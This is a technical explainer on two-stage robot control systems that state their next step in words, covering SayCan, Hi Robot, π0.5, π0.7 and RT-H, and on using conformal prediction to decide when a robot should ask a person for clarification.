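# Hierarchical robot architectures that keep a language-level decision point for asking humans

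## Robots that put their next step into words

A hierarchical robot architecture controls a robot in two stages. The first stage takes a person's request and camera images and outputs the next step as a short phrase, such as "pick up the cup". The second stage turns that phrase into movement. Before the robot moves, it can still ask a person whether the phrase is the right one.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a kitchen robot to show why a robot should sometimes ask. Someone tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The request fits both bowls, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

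In a two-stage robot, the first stage receives the instruction and pictures of the counter, and outputs "pick up the plastic bowl" before the arm moves. The second stage receives that phrase, fresh images and the current angles of the arm's joints, and outputs a short series of numerical targets that move the gripper forward and down, then close it. Once the gripper holds the bowl, the first stage runs again and outputs "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". If the first stage had initially output "pick up the metal bowl", the second stage would have carried that out just as smoothly.

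In robotics, a policy is a rule or model that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. The high-level policy outputs a phrase, called the subtask command, and passes it to the low-level policy, which produces the motion. The low-level policy usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future motions, rather than a single movement. The language-level decision point is the moment when the subtask command exists in words but the robot has not yet acted on it.

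In recent systems the low-level policy tends to be a vision-language-action model, or VLA: a neural network that takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs robot motions. A VLA normally begins as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web data to answer questions about pictures in text. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots at work, so that it assigns a high probability to the recorded action chunk given the images and the instruction. Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, describe a two-stage system from the company Physical Intelligence and write its stages as two probability distributions. In words, they are:

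> High-level policy: p(subtask command | images, request)
>
> Low-level policy: p(action chunk | images, joint positions, subtask command)

The second line doesn't include the person's request, so the request reaches the arm only through the subtask command. This makes a vague command a problem. If the high-level policy outputs "pick up the bowl", the low-level policy has to choose between plastic and metal, and by then the robot can no longer ask anyone.

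### SayCan's scoring rule

Robotics has long separated choosing a step from computing the movement. Symbolic planners did this in the 1970s, but engineers had to specify the primitive steps and their constraints. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) used a large language model to choose the step instead, and the present design is largely based on their system, SayCan.

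A language model on its own makes a poor planner for a robot. When told "I spilled my drink, can you help?", it may suggest a vacuum cleaner even when the kitchen has none and the robot could not use one. SayCan rules out such answers by limiting the model to a fixed list of the robot's skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". Ahn and colleagues drew up 551 skills, covering 17 objects, and used those that worked reliably and combined well. The software sets the request out as a dialogue, starts the robot's reply with "I would: 1.", and computes how probable each description is as the continuation.

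That score measures only relevance. The language model receives no camera image, so it may rate "pick up the apple" highly when there is no apple in view. Each skill therefore also has an estimated chance of succeeding from the current state, which roboticists call an affordance. For picking things up, the estimate comes from reinforcement learning. A simulated robot attempts the skill many times and receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and a network learns to predict that reward from the camera image, the state of the arm and the command.

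SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

> score = p(description | request, steps so far) × p(success | present state, description)

The robot carries out the skill with the highest product, adds its description to the dialogue and scores the whole list again, until "done" scores highest. To justify the multiplication, Ahn and colleagues explicitly assume that a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability the language model assigns to it, and that a skill that fails makes no progress. This rule therefore treats a failed grasp that breaks a bowl as no worse than one that closes on air.

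This example applies the rule to the two bowls, using invented numbers. The robot stands at the counter with an empty gripper, and no sponge is visible.

| Skill | Language-model score | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the plastic bowl | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.320 |
| pick up the metal bowl | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| go to the microwave | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.194 |
| done | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
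| pick up the sponge | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The plastic bowl's product is higher by 0.005, so the robot reaches for it. If the metal bowl were a little closer to the arm, so that its estimated chance of success rose from 0.90 to 0.97, its product would be 0.340, higher than the plastic bowl's. The request and the language model's scores would be the same, but the robot would be on its way to microwaving the metal bowl because it had become easier to grab.

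SayCan always picks the highest-scoring option, whether the margin is 0.005 or 0.5. But it also produces a list of readable options with a score for each, which a rule for when to ask a human would need. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses labelled past cases to set the score below which the robot can ignore an option.

The products are also rough, despite the probability notation. Only picking had a learned estimate. Ahn and colleagues rescaled the raw output of the picking network, using empirically chosen cut-offs, so that 0.2 or less counts as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain. For "go to" they used the distance to the target. They set "put down" to a constant 1.0 because the language model already places it after a pick, and "done" to a constant 0.1 so that the plan ends when nothing else is feasible. The products can therefore rank skills, but a product of 0.320 does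 not represent a 32 percent probability.

### Words, vectors, or nothing in between

Many later systems kept two stages, but not all of them put the intermediate step into words. Hi Robot did, and *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes another model that does, in which a single network first outputs the subtask command and then the action chunk. Physical Intelligence's *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (2025) gives a practical reason for using words. Pretraining on web data already teaches a vision-language model to answer questions about images in text, and "which object should the robot grasp next?" is another such question. The post also notes that people can inspect the commands because they are in natural language.

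*π0.7* (2026) presents a newer Physical Intelligence model that follows language instructions through multi-stage kitchen tasks. In the company's overview of it, a high-level policy still outputs a subtask instruction in words, and a world model supplies a visual subgoal alongside it. The low-level policy receives both, so a person who checks only the instruction checks only part of what steers the arm.

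*Helix*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, passes a list of numbers, rather than words, from its slower stage to its faster one. The slower stage, System 2, is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that runs seven to nine times a second. It condenses the images, the robot's pose and the user's command into "a single continuous latent vector". The faster stage, System 1, has 80 million parameters and uses the latest vector to control the upper body 200 times a second. Figure trained both stages together, so errors in the motion also adjusted System 2 through the vector. System 2 learned to produce whatever numbers helped System 1 reproduce the demonstrations, without anyone assigning them meanings.

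In the successor model, Helix 02, System 1 still receives a sequence of "semantic latents", which are vectors. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* could leave a different impression because it illustrates the work of System 2 with sentences like "Carry the bowls to the counter", but these sentences describe behaviours that System 2 can specify. Figure has since moved further from language models in at least one respect. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that the company trained Helix 2.5, announced in September 2026, from random weights on its own data about human behaviour, whereas Helix 02 had started from a pretrained vision-language model. The argument from web pretraining carries little weight for a model trained that way.

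NVIDIA's humanoid model also passes vectors between its modules. According to NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), the vision-language module runs ten times a second and produces one vector for each token, which is a piece of text or of an image. Each image accounts for 64 tokens. The action module uses all of these vectors to output actions in chunks of 16. The vectors come from the twelfth layer of the language model, in the middle of the network, because NVIDIA found that middle-layer vectors gave faster inference and a higher success rate than final-layer ones. A language model picks its next word from the final layer, so GR00T N1 takes its vectors before any word has been picked.

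A flat VLA turns a request directly into motions, with no intermediate output. This affected Shi and colleagues' comparison of Hi Robot with a flat VLA, in which human raters judged whether each system had understood the request. The raters could read Hi Robot's subtask commands, but for the flat VLA they had to watch the arm and guess what it was trying to do.

All of these designs eventually turn text into vectors. In SayCan, for example, a separate language model converts the command phrase into a sentence embedding, which the picking policy receives as its command. The important difference is whether the text or the vector comes first. In SayCan the text comes first, so editing the phrase also changes the embedding that the low-level policy receives.

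That is why only the verbal interface gives the robot something to ask about. A robot whose stages communicate in words can offer a person two phrases for the two bowls, and the person's answer is a phrase in the form the low-level policy expects. Shi and colleagues tested something close to this when they had an expert type the commands in place of Hi Robot's high-level policy. The low-level policy handled the typed commands like any others.

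When a vector connects the stages, the alternatives are two lists of numbers. Engineers could train System 2 to print a sentence next to its vector, but nothing would force the two to agree, and deleting "metal" from the sentence would not change the vector. In a flat VLA, the alternatives are different trajectories. Two of them may end at different bowls, or they may approach the same bowl a centimetre apart, and the output doesn't indicate which. A person could still press a stop button on any of these robots, but by then the arm would already be moving.

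Designers of latent interfaces gave up readability so that the stages could exchange more detail. The phrase "pick up the plastic bowl" leaves out the grip, the speed and the angle of approach, all of which a vector could in principle carry. A continuous signal also makes the stages easier to train jointly. In Hi Robot the two stages train separately, and Shi and colleagues list as a limitation that only the training examples fit the high-level policy to what the low-level policy can do. They suggest coupling the two more closely in future.

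An engineer can still add a language-level decision point to a VLA that lacks one by placing a separate high-level policy in front of it. GR00T N1 and Helix both accept text instructions, so either could carry out commands such as "pick up the plastic bowl" from such a policy. The combined robot would have a language-level decision point whatever form the information inside the VLA takes. Hi Robot was built this way. Its low-level policy is a version of π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence that counts as flat when it runs alone, and Shi and colleagues note that other policies that take language commands could be used instead.

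### What the right words leave open

Suppose the robot has asked, the person has answered, and the subtask command, "pick up the plastic bowl", is correct. The robot can still get the job wrong in two different ways.

The robot may reach for the plastic bowl, close the gripper on the rim and let the bowl slip. This is an execution failure, because the low-level policy attempted what the command described but did not achieve it. SayCan's success estimate should make such failures rarer, but it is calculated before the motion and so does not reflect the outcome. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not easily react when a skill fails despite a high estimate. The problem is worse because SayCan adds the chosen skill to the dialogue whether or not it worked, so the language model scores the next step as though the gripper held the bowl. Because SayCan treats putting things down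 as always possible, the robot may well travel to the microwave and try to put down a bowl it isn't holding.

Or the arm may grasp and lift the metal bowl cleanly when the command was for something else. This is a command-motion mismatch, in which the low-level policy performs a different action from the one commanded. One plausible cause is habit from training. Physical Intelligence compares π0 on its own to a person on "autopilot". The model learned to clear tables by putting trash in the garbage and dishes in the bin, and it tends to do that whatever the user has asked for. Shi and colleagues saw their flat baseline revert to picking up every object in sight when prompted to pick up only some of them.

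Those lapses happened with long or changing requests, which a flat VLA also handles badly. Shi and colleagues report that Hi Robot's low-level policy carried out short commands from an expert almost flawlessly. They tested only three kinds of task, all of which the policy had training data for, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar kitchens.

The two faults also need different checks. A sensor that detects only whether the gripper is holding a bowl would catch the bowl that slipped but miss the metal one.

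## How Hi Robot and π0.5 choose a subtask

In both Hi Robot and π0.5, a high-level policy chooses a command before the arm acts. When human experts chose the commands instead, Hi Robot's arm worked almost flawlessly, but π0.5 made less progress than it had with its own commands. The case for keeping the language step depends partly on what explains this difference.

### One command a second

Hi Robot consists of two networks that both started as PaliGemma, a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned one to output subtask commands. The other is π0, which adds an "action expert", a set of weights that produces the motion by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them over several steps until they form an action chunk.

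Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian sandwich and mentions an allergy to pickles. The high-level policy receives the request and images from the base and wrist cameras, and outputs "pick up one slice of bread". π0 receives that phrase and outputs one action chunk after another. A second later the high-level policy runs again on new images. If the bread is still on the table, the sensible output is the same phrase, and once the gripper holds the bread it is the next step. When the user speaks, the high-level policy runs immediately instead of waiting for the timer. (It can also add a spoken reply, which the software strips out before π0 receives the command.)

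Shi and colleagues note that a more sophisticated system could detect when the robot has finished a command and only then choose the next one, but the timer worked well enough for them. The timer creates about 300 language-level decision points in a five-minute task, and the robot could ask a question at any of them, but at most of them the system will just repeat the previous command. The command can also change while the arm is halfway through a reach. A robot that asks before acting would then have to stop the arm, or keep following the old command, until it got an answer.

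### Requests written after the fact

Hi Robot's training data began as recordings of people operating the robots remotely. Each recording had only a coarse label such as "make a sandwich", so the team cut the recordings into skills that mostly lasted one to three seconds and labelled each piece, for example "pick up one piece of lettuce". They also used simple rules to extract small corrective movements from the raw motion data and give them labels like "move the right arm to the left".

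This produced many images paired with commands, but hardly any of the requests that real users make. For example, nobody in the recordings mentions being lactose intolerant. Shi and colleagues used a large vision-language model to generate the missing requests from the commands. They showed it the camera images, the skills the robot had already performed and the next command, and prompted it for something a user might have said that would lead to that command. For "pick up KitKat", a suitable request is "Can you get me something sweet?" The model's instructions covered several situations, including users who say what the robot should not do, correct an earlier command or have dietary restrictions.

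The high-level policy then learned to predict the original command, one token at a time, from the images and the invented request. Shi and colleagues trained a separate high-level policy for each kind of task, although they say one policy could in principle cover them all.

Working backwards can make it harder to tell from the policy's probabilities when the robot should ask. If the shelf holds both a KitKat and a bag of Skittles, "something sweet" fits either, but the training example marks only the KitKat as correct because the operator picked it up. Over many such examples, the policy may learn to divide its probability between sweets according to how often the operators picked up each one. A high probability for "pick up KitKat" could then mean either that the request was clearly for a KitKat or that operators often picked up KitKats in the recordings.

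### Testing Hi Robot

The evaluation used three tasks: clearing a table, making sandwiches, and grocery shopping, in which a two-armed mobile robot moves items from a shelf into a basket. Many requests conflicted with the behavior the robot had learned. For instance, the table recordings show complete clean-ups, but the test prompts included "bus all the yellowish things" and a request to take away the trash but leave the dishes. The high-level policy also had to apply household knowledge, for example by treating a reusable plastic cup as a dish and a paper cup as trash.

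Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials per task for each method, and the evaluator scored them without knowing which method was running. Instruction accuracy is the share of a trial's commands that fit both the request and the scene. Task progress is the share of objects that end up in the right place or arrangement. These two measures correspond roughly to plan success and task success, but they give partial credit. The evaluator could probably still recognize the flat VLA, because it produces no readable commands.

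Hi Robot averaged over 40% higher instruction accuracy than a version in which GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, filled the high-level role above the same π0. GPT-4o's prompt listed the most common skill labels to choose from, but it still produced commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle", sometimes labelled every object "plate" or "spoon", and issued new pickup commands while the gripper was still full. SayCan could not have produced the Bermuda Triangle command because it only scores descriptions already on its list, which is a much stronger constraint than asking a model to choose from a list.

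Two further comparisons show that Hi Robot needed both the invented requests and the two-stage design. Without the invented requests, the high-level policy still gave commands that matched the images, but they didn't respect the user's restrictions, and pickles went into a sandwich when the user had ruled them out. A flat version of π0, trained on the same requests but without the separate high-level step, often went back to clearing the whole table.

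Hi Robot nearly matched the results with the expert's typed commands. Shi and colleagues conclude from this comparison that failures come more from reasoning than from movement.

### π0.5 and its factorisation

Black and colleagues write the output of π0.5's single network as a joint probability over a subtask command and an action chunk, and split it in two:

> π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) × π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

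Here o stands for the camera images and the robot's joint positions, ℓ for the user's request, ℓ̂ for the subtask command and a for the action chunk. The last factor, the high-level step, gives the probability of each command given the request and the scene. The factor before it is the low-level step.

By the chain rule of probability, any joint distribution over commands and motions can be written as π(a | o, ℓ̂, ℓ) × π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ). π0.5 also assumes that the motions a don't depend on the request ℓ once the command ℓ̂ is fixed, so the first factor becomes π(a | o, ℓ̂), as in Hi Robot.

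The two bowls show what this buys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for "place the bowl in the microwave" the network gives "pick up the plastic bowl" a probability of 0.6 and "pick up the metal bowl" 0.4. Suppose also that the arm goes to the bowl named in the command 97% of the time and to the other one 3% of the time. If the robot samples its command from these probabilities, the chance that it ends up at the metal bowl is

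> 0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.406

Once a person reads the two options and picks the plastic bowl, the chance that the arm reaches for the metal one falls to 3%. The vagueness of "the bowl" no longer matters because the original request can no longer influence the arm. The remaining errors happen when the arm's motion doesn't match the command, and asking about the wording can't reduce them.

At run time the network first generates the command as text. It then produces 50 actions, enough for one second of movement, in ten flow-matching steps. As in Hi Robot, the high-level step, which generates the text, runs less often than the low-level step, which generates the motion. The high-level step uses all four cameras, including one that faces backwards, while the low-level step uses only the forward and wrist cameras. A command can therefore refer to something that is not yet in the low-level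 step's view.

### Labels and spoken demonstrations

π0.5 learned to choose commands from two kinds of robot data. The larger part consists of hand-made labels. For every robot recording that involved several subtasks, annotators described the individual steps, such as "adjust the blanket" or "pick up pillow", and the network learned to output the label and then the motion that goes with it. It also learned to output bounding boxes around the relevant objects before it named the subtask. A box of this kind could show which of two bowls the words "the bowl" refer to.

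Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including fixed robot arms and captioned pictures from the web. The web data matters for choosing subtasks. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to the overall household scores in one experiment, but it clearly hurt performance in the experiment that compared ways of choosing the subtask.

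The second kind of robot data, which Black and colleagues call verbal instructions, comes from experts who steered a robot with words. They watched it work and chose one subtask command after another, which the already trained low-level policy carried out. Because the experts saw how π0.5's own low-level policy responded, they could learn which commands worked, and the high-level step could learn this from them. Labels on recordings don't provide this information, because they describe what a human operator made the arm do. Verbal instructions made up only about 11% of the high-level data from mobile robots, yet removing them made the robot perform significantly worse.

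Hi Robot's high-level policy learned from recordings of human operators, so its training data had no examples of π0 struggling with a command.

### When a person gives the commands

To measure how much the high-level step contributes, Black and colleagues kept π0.5's low-level process and varied the source of its commands. They scored the robots in mock homes on four tasks: putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. They normally ran ten trials per task and gave points for partial progress. With four dishes, for example, a robot could earn one point for picking up each dish and another for putting it in the sink.

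| Source of the command at run time | Subtask examples in training? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 itself | yes | best |
| none, request goes straight to the low-level step | yes | second best |
| expert human | yes | below both of the above |
| none, request goes straight to the low-level step | no | significantly worse than the full model |
| GPT-4, given a list of common labels | yes | worst |

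Black and colleagues included a human choosing the commands as an upper bound, but π0.5 did better choosing its own. The second-best version never produced a command, which also weakens the case for having robots state their next step. Most of the benefit of subtasks seems to come from training on them, and writing them out at run time adds less. A bad source of commands can be worse than none, since the robot did better with only the original request than with commands chosen by GPT-4.

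Differences in the requests explain a good deal of why the expert human did best in Hi Robot but not in π0.5. Hi Robot's users had allergies, made exceptions and changed their minds, so their requests needed interpretation. "Place the dishes in the sink" needs very little, and the laundry task involved one piece of clothing and one basket. The robot could understand these requests too, so the expert's perfect understanding gave no advantage.

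The expert could still lose points by giving a sensible command at the wrong moment, or in words that the low-level step handled less well than the usual labels. Black and colleagues suggest that the high-level model learned strategies that help the low-level policy succeed, which is consistent with the benefit of the verbal instructions. Their experiment doesn't separate the effects of timing, wording and the order of steps, so the exact reason remains a guess. The breakdown by task is also not entirely clear, because it lists the dishes both among the tasks for which high-level inference is critical and among those that are less sensitive to the choice of high-level policy.

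The case for keeping the language step is easier to make with Hi Robot, because its errors were mostly in the commands, which a person can read before the arm moves. Without the commands, the robot would still make these errors, but a person couldn't see them in advance.

The π0.5 result makes performance a weaker argument for keeping the subtask step at run time. On tasks like these, an engineer who needs a faster robot could skip the step and still have the second-best system in the comparison. The better reason to keep it is that it lets the robot ask a human, and the version with the step also scored highest on task progress.

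The same result is also relevant to which questions a robot should ask. The kitchen's owner knows whether the metal bowl may go in the microwave, but she probably doesn't know whether this arm does better if it opens the drawer before or after picking up the spoon. Her answer about the drawer could well be worse than the robot's own choice. None of the four tasks required the robot to resolve an ambiguous request, so the experiment provides little evidence about how useful her answer to the question about the bowls would be.

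Neither Hi Robot nor π0.5 has a calibrated rule for when to ask a human. Both high-level steps assign probabilities to possible commands, but the robot acts on whichever command is produced, regardless of its probability. Some of Hi Robot's invented dialogues contain clarifications, so it can produce one, but Shi and colleagues set no threshold for when it should and guarantee no limit on how many wrong commands the robot would carry out. Black and colleagues describe no way for π0.5 to ask.

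### Finer commands in RT-H

The commands don't have to name an object or a subtask. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents a Google DeepMind system that first outputs a short description of the movement, called a language motion, such as "move arm forward" or "rotate arm right", and then the movement itself. A single vision-language model with 55 billion parameters does both steps in separate queries.

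Software generates the labels without human annotation. It converts the gripper's and base's movements at each moment into words, leaving out small components and putting the largest movement first. When the arm moves forward while the gripper starts to close, the label is "move arm forward and close gripper". This produced more than 2,500 different phrases.

RT-H's version of the factorisation keeps the request in the motion factor. With g for the task and z for the language motion, it is

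> π(a, z | o, g) = π(z | o, g) × π(a | o, g, z)

The system needs g there because "move arm forward" is too vague to determine the movement. Given that phrase, the arm should move differently when it is heading to a napkin dispenser than when it is next to a cereal dispenser it mustn't hit.

Belkhale and colleagues also found that RT-H's choice of phrase limits its performance. On held-out kitchen recordings, the mean squared error of the predicted actions was 30.2 for RT-2, an earlier flat VLA, and 24.9 for RT-H. When RT-H received the correct phrase instead of its own prediction, the error fell to 17.9. On eight difficult tasks with real robots, RT-H beat RT-2 by 15% on average, and it succeeded at a very high rate when a person corrected its phrases as it worked. RT-H performed much worse when each phrase was replaced with an arbitrary class label, so the wording helped the network learn.

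As in Hi Robot, these errors appear in the words, but a person would find them harder to judge in advance. "Move arm forward" describes a reach towards either bowl. If the user asked the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", the motion step still receives that vague request and has to choose a bowl without naming it. Belkhale and colleagues describe a trade-off in which finer phrases give the motion step more guidance but are harder to predict. Finer phrases have another drawback for a robot that asks people questions, because people care which bowl it picks but rarely have an opinion about whether its arm should move forward.

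### What the newer models still put into words

π0.7, from April 2026, is the newest numbered model that Physical Intelligence lists. An entry dated October 13, 2026 announces access for outside developers to the company's "latest robotics models" without naming them there.

π0.7 still uses readable subtasks, but they have become one input among several. According to *π0.7*, a subtask can come from the high-level policy or from a person, or the robot can run without one. The visual subgoals, which are generated pictures of what the cameras should see a few seconds later, are optional too. The motion model also receives the overall task and settings for speed and quality. During training the developers randomly left out parts of this input so that the model could cope with whatever combination it received.

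| System | Example of the text step | What the motion step receives besides sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot | "pick up one slice of bread" | the subtask command |
| π0.5 | "pick up the plate" | the subtask command |
| RT-H | "move arm forward" | the language motion and the overall task |
| π0.7 | "open the fridge door" | the overall task, settings for speed, quality and control mode, and optionally the subtask command and subgoal images |

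The pictures supply details that a command omits, such as how to grasp the fridge handle. A separate image-generating model produces them from the current camera views and the subtask command, so correcting the command also corrects the picture. The software makes a new picture when the command changes or after four seconds. The arm keeps moving in the meantime and uses the latest picture available, so it can briefly have a new command and an old picture.

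*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) also describes a wider interface between the two levels, with a low-level policy trained to accept several kinds of steering command from the high-level policy.

π0.7 also adds a third result on human commands. Its developers talked it through unfamiliar kitchen jobs, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one instruction at a time. Asking for the whole job at once would not have worked, they write, because such tasks are too complex. They then used the recorded instructions to train a high-level policy, and across five tasks the robot did roughly as well with this policy as it had with the human coach. So the person was ahead in Hi Robot, behind in π0.5 and about level here. In π0.7's case the policy had learned from the coach's own instructions for the same tasks, which makes a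 tie unsurprising. The experiment does give a performance reason for keeping subtasks, at least for long jobs that the robot has never done.

For a robot that asks questions, the largest change from π0.5 to π0.7 is that the motion model again receives the overall task along with the subtask. In the example with the bowls, the original request no longer reached the arm once the person had answered. In π0.7, if someone asks for the metal bowl by mistake and then approves "pick up the plastic bowl", the motion model receives both phrases, and nothing in the design guarantees that it will follow the newer one. An engineer who adds questions to such a robot should write the answer into the overall task as well as the subtask.

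## Conformal prediction as a rule for when to ask

When a high-level policy assigns probabilities to possible commands, the simplest rule is for the robot to ask if no command scores above a fixed cut-off, such as 0.6. But a language model that gives a command a probability of 0.6 isn't necessarily right 60% of the time, so the owner can't tell from the cut-off how often the robot will be wrong. KnowNo (for "know when you don't know"), a system by Ren and colleagues, instead sets the cut-off using several hundred labelled past cases. It takes the scores that the model gave to the right command in those cases and computes a threshold that the right command should clear in a chosen share of new cases, such as 85%.

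KnowNo came out before Hi Robot and π0.5, and its high-level policy is a language model without camera input. Most of the experiments used Google's PaLM-2L, which received a written list of the objects in view.

### From plan to multiple-choice question

Each time the robot needs a next step, KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model receives a description of the scene, the user's request and a few worked examples from other scenes. It writes four candidate steps that differ in meaning.
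2. The software adds a fifth candidate, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E.
3. The language model receives the list with the instruction to answer with a single letter. Its probabilities for A, B, C, D and E as the next token become the scores of the five options.
4. The software removes every option that scores below the threshold. The options that remain are the prediction set.
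5. If exactly one option remains, the low-level policy carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks the person to choose.

SayCan scored each command by the probability of its words. That works less well when a model writes its own candidates, because a longer phrase multiplies more probabilities and so tends to score lower. Different wordings of the same step also split its probability. "Open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it" could each score low even if the model gives the step a high probability overall. Labelling each candidate with a single letter and scoring the letter removes the effect of length, and it avoids splitting the probability as long as the candidates differ in meaning.

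The fifth option is for scenes where all four candidates are wrong. If it passes the threshold and is the right answer, the person tells the robot what to do instead.

### Setting the threshold

Write x for the text that the model receives, including the lettered options, y for the correct letter, and f(x)_y for the model's probability of that letter. The calibration set contains N cases for which someone has marked the correct letter. Each case gets a nonconformity score, which is high when the model gave the correct option a low probability:

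> κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ)_yᵢ

The user chooses ε, the share of errors she will accept. The software sorts the N scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score, q̂, is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉/N empirical quantile of the scores. For a new case, the prediction set is

> C(x) = { y : f(x)_y ≥ 1 − q̂ }

and conformal prediction guarantees the coverage

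> P(the correct y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the user accepts 15% errors. Then (19 + 1) × 0.85 = 17, so q̂ is the 17th smallest nonconformity score. Here are 19 invented probabilities that a model gave to the correct option, from highest to lowest:

> 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.84, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.68, 0.63, 0.56, 0.51, 0.44, 0.36, 0.29, **0.21**, 0.14, 0.06

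The 17th is 0.21, so q̂ is 0.79 and an option needs a probability of at least 0.21 to stay in the set.

Ren and colleagues use the same threshold in their two-bowl illustration. The model gives "put plastic bowl in microwave" 0.44 and "put metal bowl in microwave" 0.41, while two waste-bin options get 0.08 and 0.03. Only the two microwave options exceed 0.21, so the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" (They label 0.21 the "quantile" in the drawing, but in their formulas it is 1 − q̂.) A robot that always took the top option would have chosen the plastic bowl, by a margin of 0.03.

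In another of their scenes, an apple and a dirty sponge are on the counter, and the user says that "it" is rotten and asks the robot to dispose of it. The model gives 0.56 to putting the apple in the compost bin, 0.20 to the sponge in the landfill bin, 0.12 to the apple in the landfill bin, 0.08 to the sponge in the compost bin and 0.04 to an unlisted option. With a threshold of 0.21, only the apple in the compost bin remains, and the robot acts. If the user of the invented calibration set accepted an error rate of only 10%, q̂ would be the 18th score and the threshold would fall to 0.14. The robot would then ask whether she meant the apple or the sponge. At 5%, the threshold would be 0.06 and it would offer her four options.

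To prove the guarantee, suppose the 19 calibration cases and the new case all come from the same source, so that nothing distinguishes the new one except that it came last. If all 20 nonconformity scores are sorted from smallest to largest, the new case's score is equally likely to be in any position (ignoring ties). The correct option is left out of the set only if the new score is larger than the 17th smallest of the other 19, which puts it in position 18, 19 or 20. The chance of that is 3/20, or 15%.

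The guarantee does not depend on how good the language model is. A poor model gives the correct options low probabilities in the calibration cases too, which lowers the threshold, so more options pass it and the robot asks more often. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) makes the general point that the guarantee holds for any score, while the choice of score affects the size of the sets. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced PaLM-2L with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E over A and B regardless of what the options were. KnowNo still chose the right plan in 87% of cases, against a target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L.

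When a person is available to help, the coverage guarantee extends to the robot's plans. If the correct option is in the set, the robot carries it out when it is the only option, and otherwise the person picks it. If the person answers truthfully, the robot can go wrong only when the correct option is missing from the set.

### One calibration set for many requests

The guaranteed 85% is an average over random draws of both the next request and the calibration set. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. A robot's owner, however, will probably calibrate once and keep the threshold for months. If her calibration set happens to contain too many easy cases, the threshold will be too high that whole time.

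The true coverage for any particular calibration set is fixed but unknown. Across calibration sets, it follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. With 19 cases and ε = 0.15, coverage averages 85%, but about one calibration set in a hundred gives less than 63%. With 400 cases, that one-in-a-hundred threshold rises to about 81%.

Ren and colleagues use this to give what they call a dataset-conditional guarantee. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of the calibration set,

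> P(the correct y is in C(x) | this calibration set) ≥ Beta⁻¹(δ; N + 1 − v, v), where v = ⌊(N + 1)ε̂⌋

Here Beta⁻¹(δ; a, b) is the value that a Beta variable with parameters a and b falls below with probability δ, the brackets mean rounding down, and ε̂ is the error rate used to compute the threshold. They take N = 400 and δ = 0.01, then lower ε̂ below ε until the right-hand side reaches the target coverage. For 85% coverage, ε̂ is about 0.11, so q̂ is the 357th smallest of the 400 scores instead of the 341st. The robot asks somewhat more often as a result, but 99 out of 100 calibration sets give a threshold with at least the promised coverage, though the owner can't tell whether hers is one of them.

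### Tasks with several steps

A robot that clears a table makes many choices in a row. If each had 85% coverage and the errors were independent, three choices would all be covered only 0.85³ = 61% of the time. But the steps aren't independent, because each action changes the scene for the next choice.

Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole episodes. Someone labels the correct step at each point in an episode, and the episode's score is the lowest probability that the model gave to any of these correct steps:

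> f(episode) = min over t of f(xᵗ)_yᵗ

If the model gave the correct steps 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80, the episode takes the lowest value, 0.35, and its nonconformity score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The rest of the calibration is the same as before, but with 19 or 400 episodes instead of single cases.

At run time, the robot can apply the episode threshold to each step as it comes, since it can't wait until the episode ends to find its lowest score. This is equivalent to checking the lowest score, because the minimum of several numbers is above a threshold exactly when all of them are. The correct sequence is therefore covered exactly when the correct option is in the set at every step.

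For example, suppose that the 17th smallest of 19 episode scores is 0.88, so the threshold is 0.12. In a new episode with invented scores, the robot has to heat food in the plastic bowl:

| Step | Two highest-scoring options | At or above 0.12 | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick up the plastic bowl, 0.44; pick up the metal bowl, 0.41 | both | asks |
| 2 | put the plastic bowl in the microwave, 0.83; put it in the sink, 0.07 | the first | acts |
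| 3 | close the microwave door, 0.71; pick up the metal bowl, 0.16 | both | asks |

The lowest score of a correct step is 0.44, so this episode is covered. The robot asks a question in the third step because the task is longer. With the threshold of 0.21 from the single-step example, it would have closed the door without asking. Longer episodes contain more correct steps that the model might score low, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more at every step, including the easy ones.

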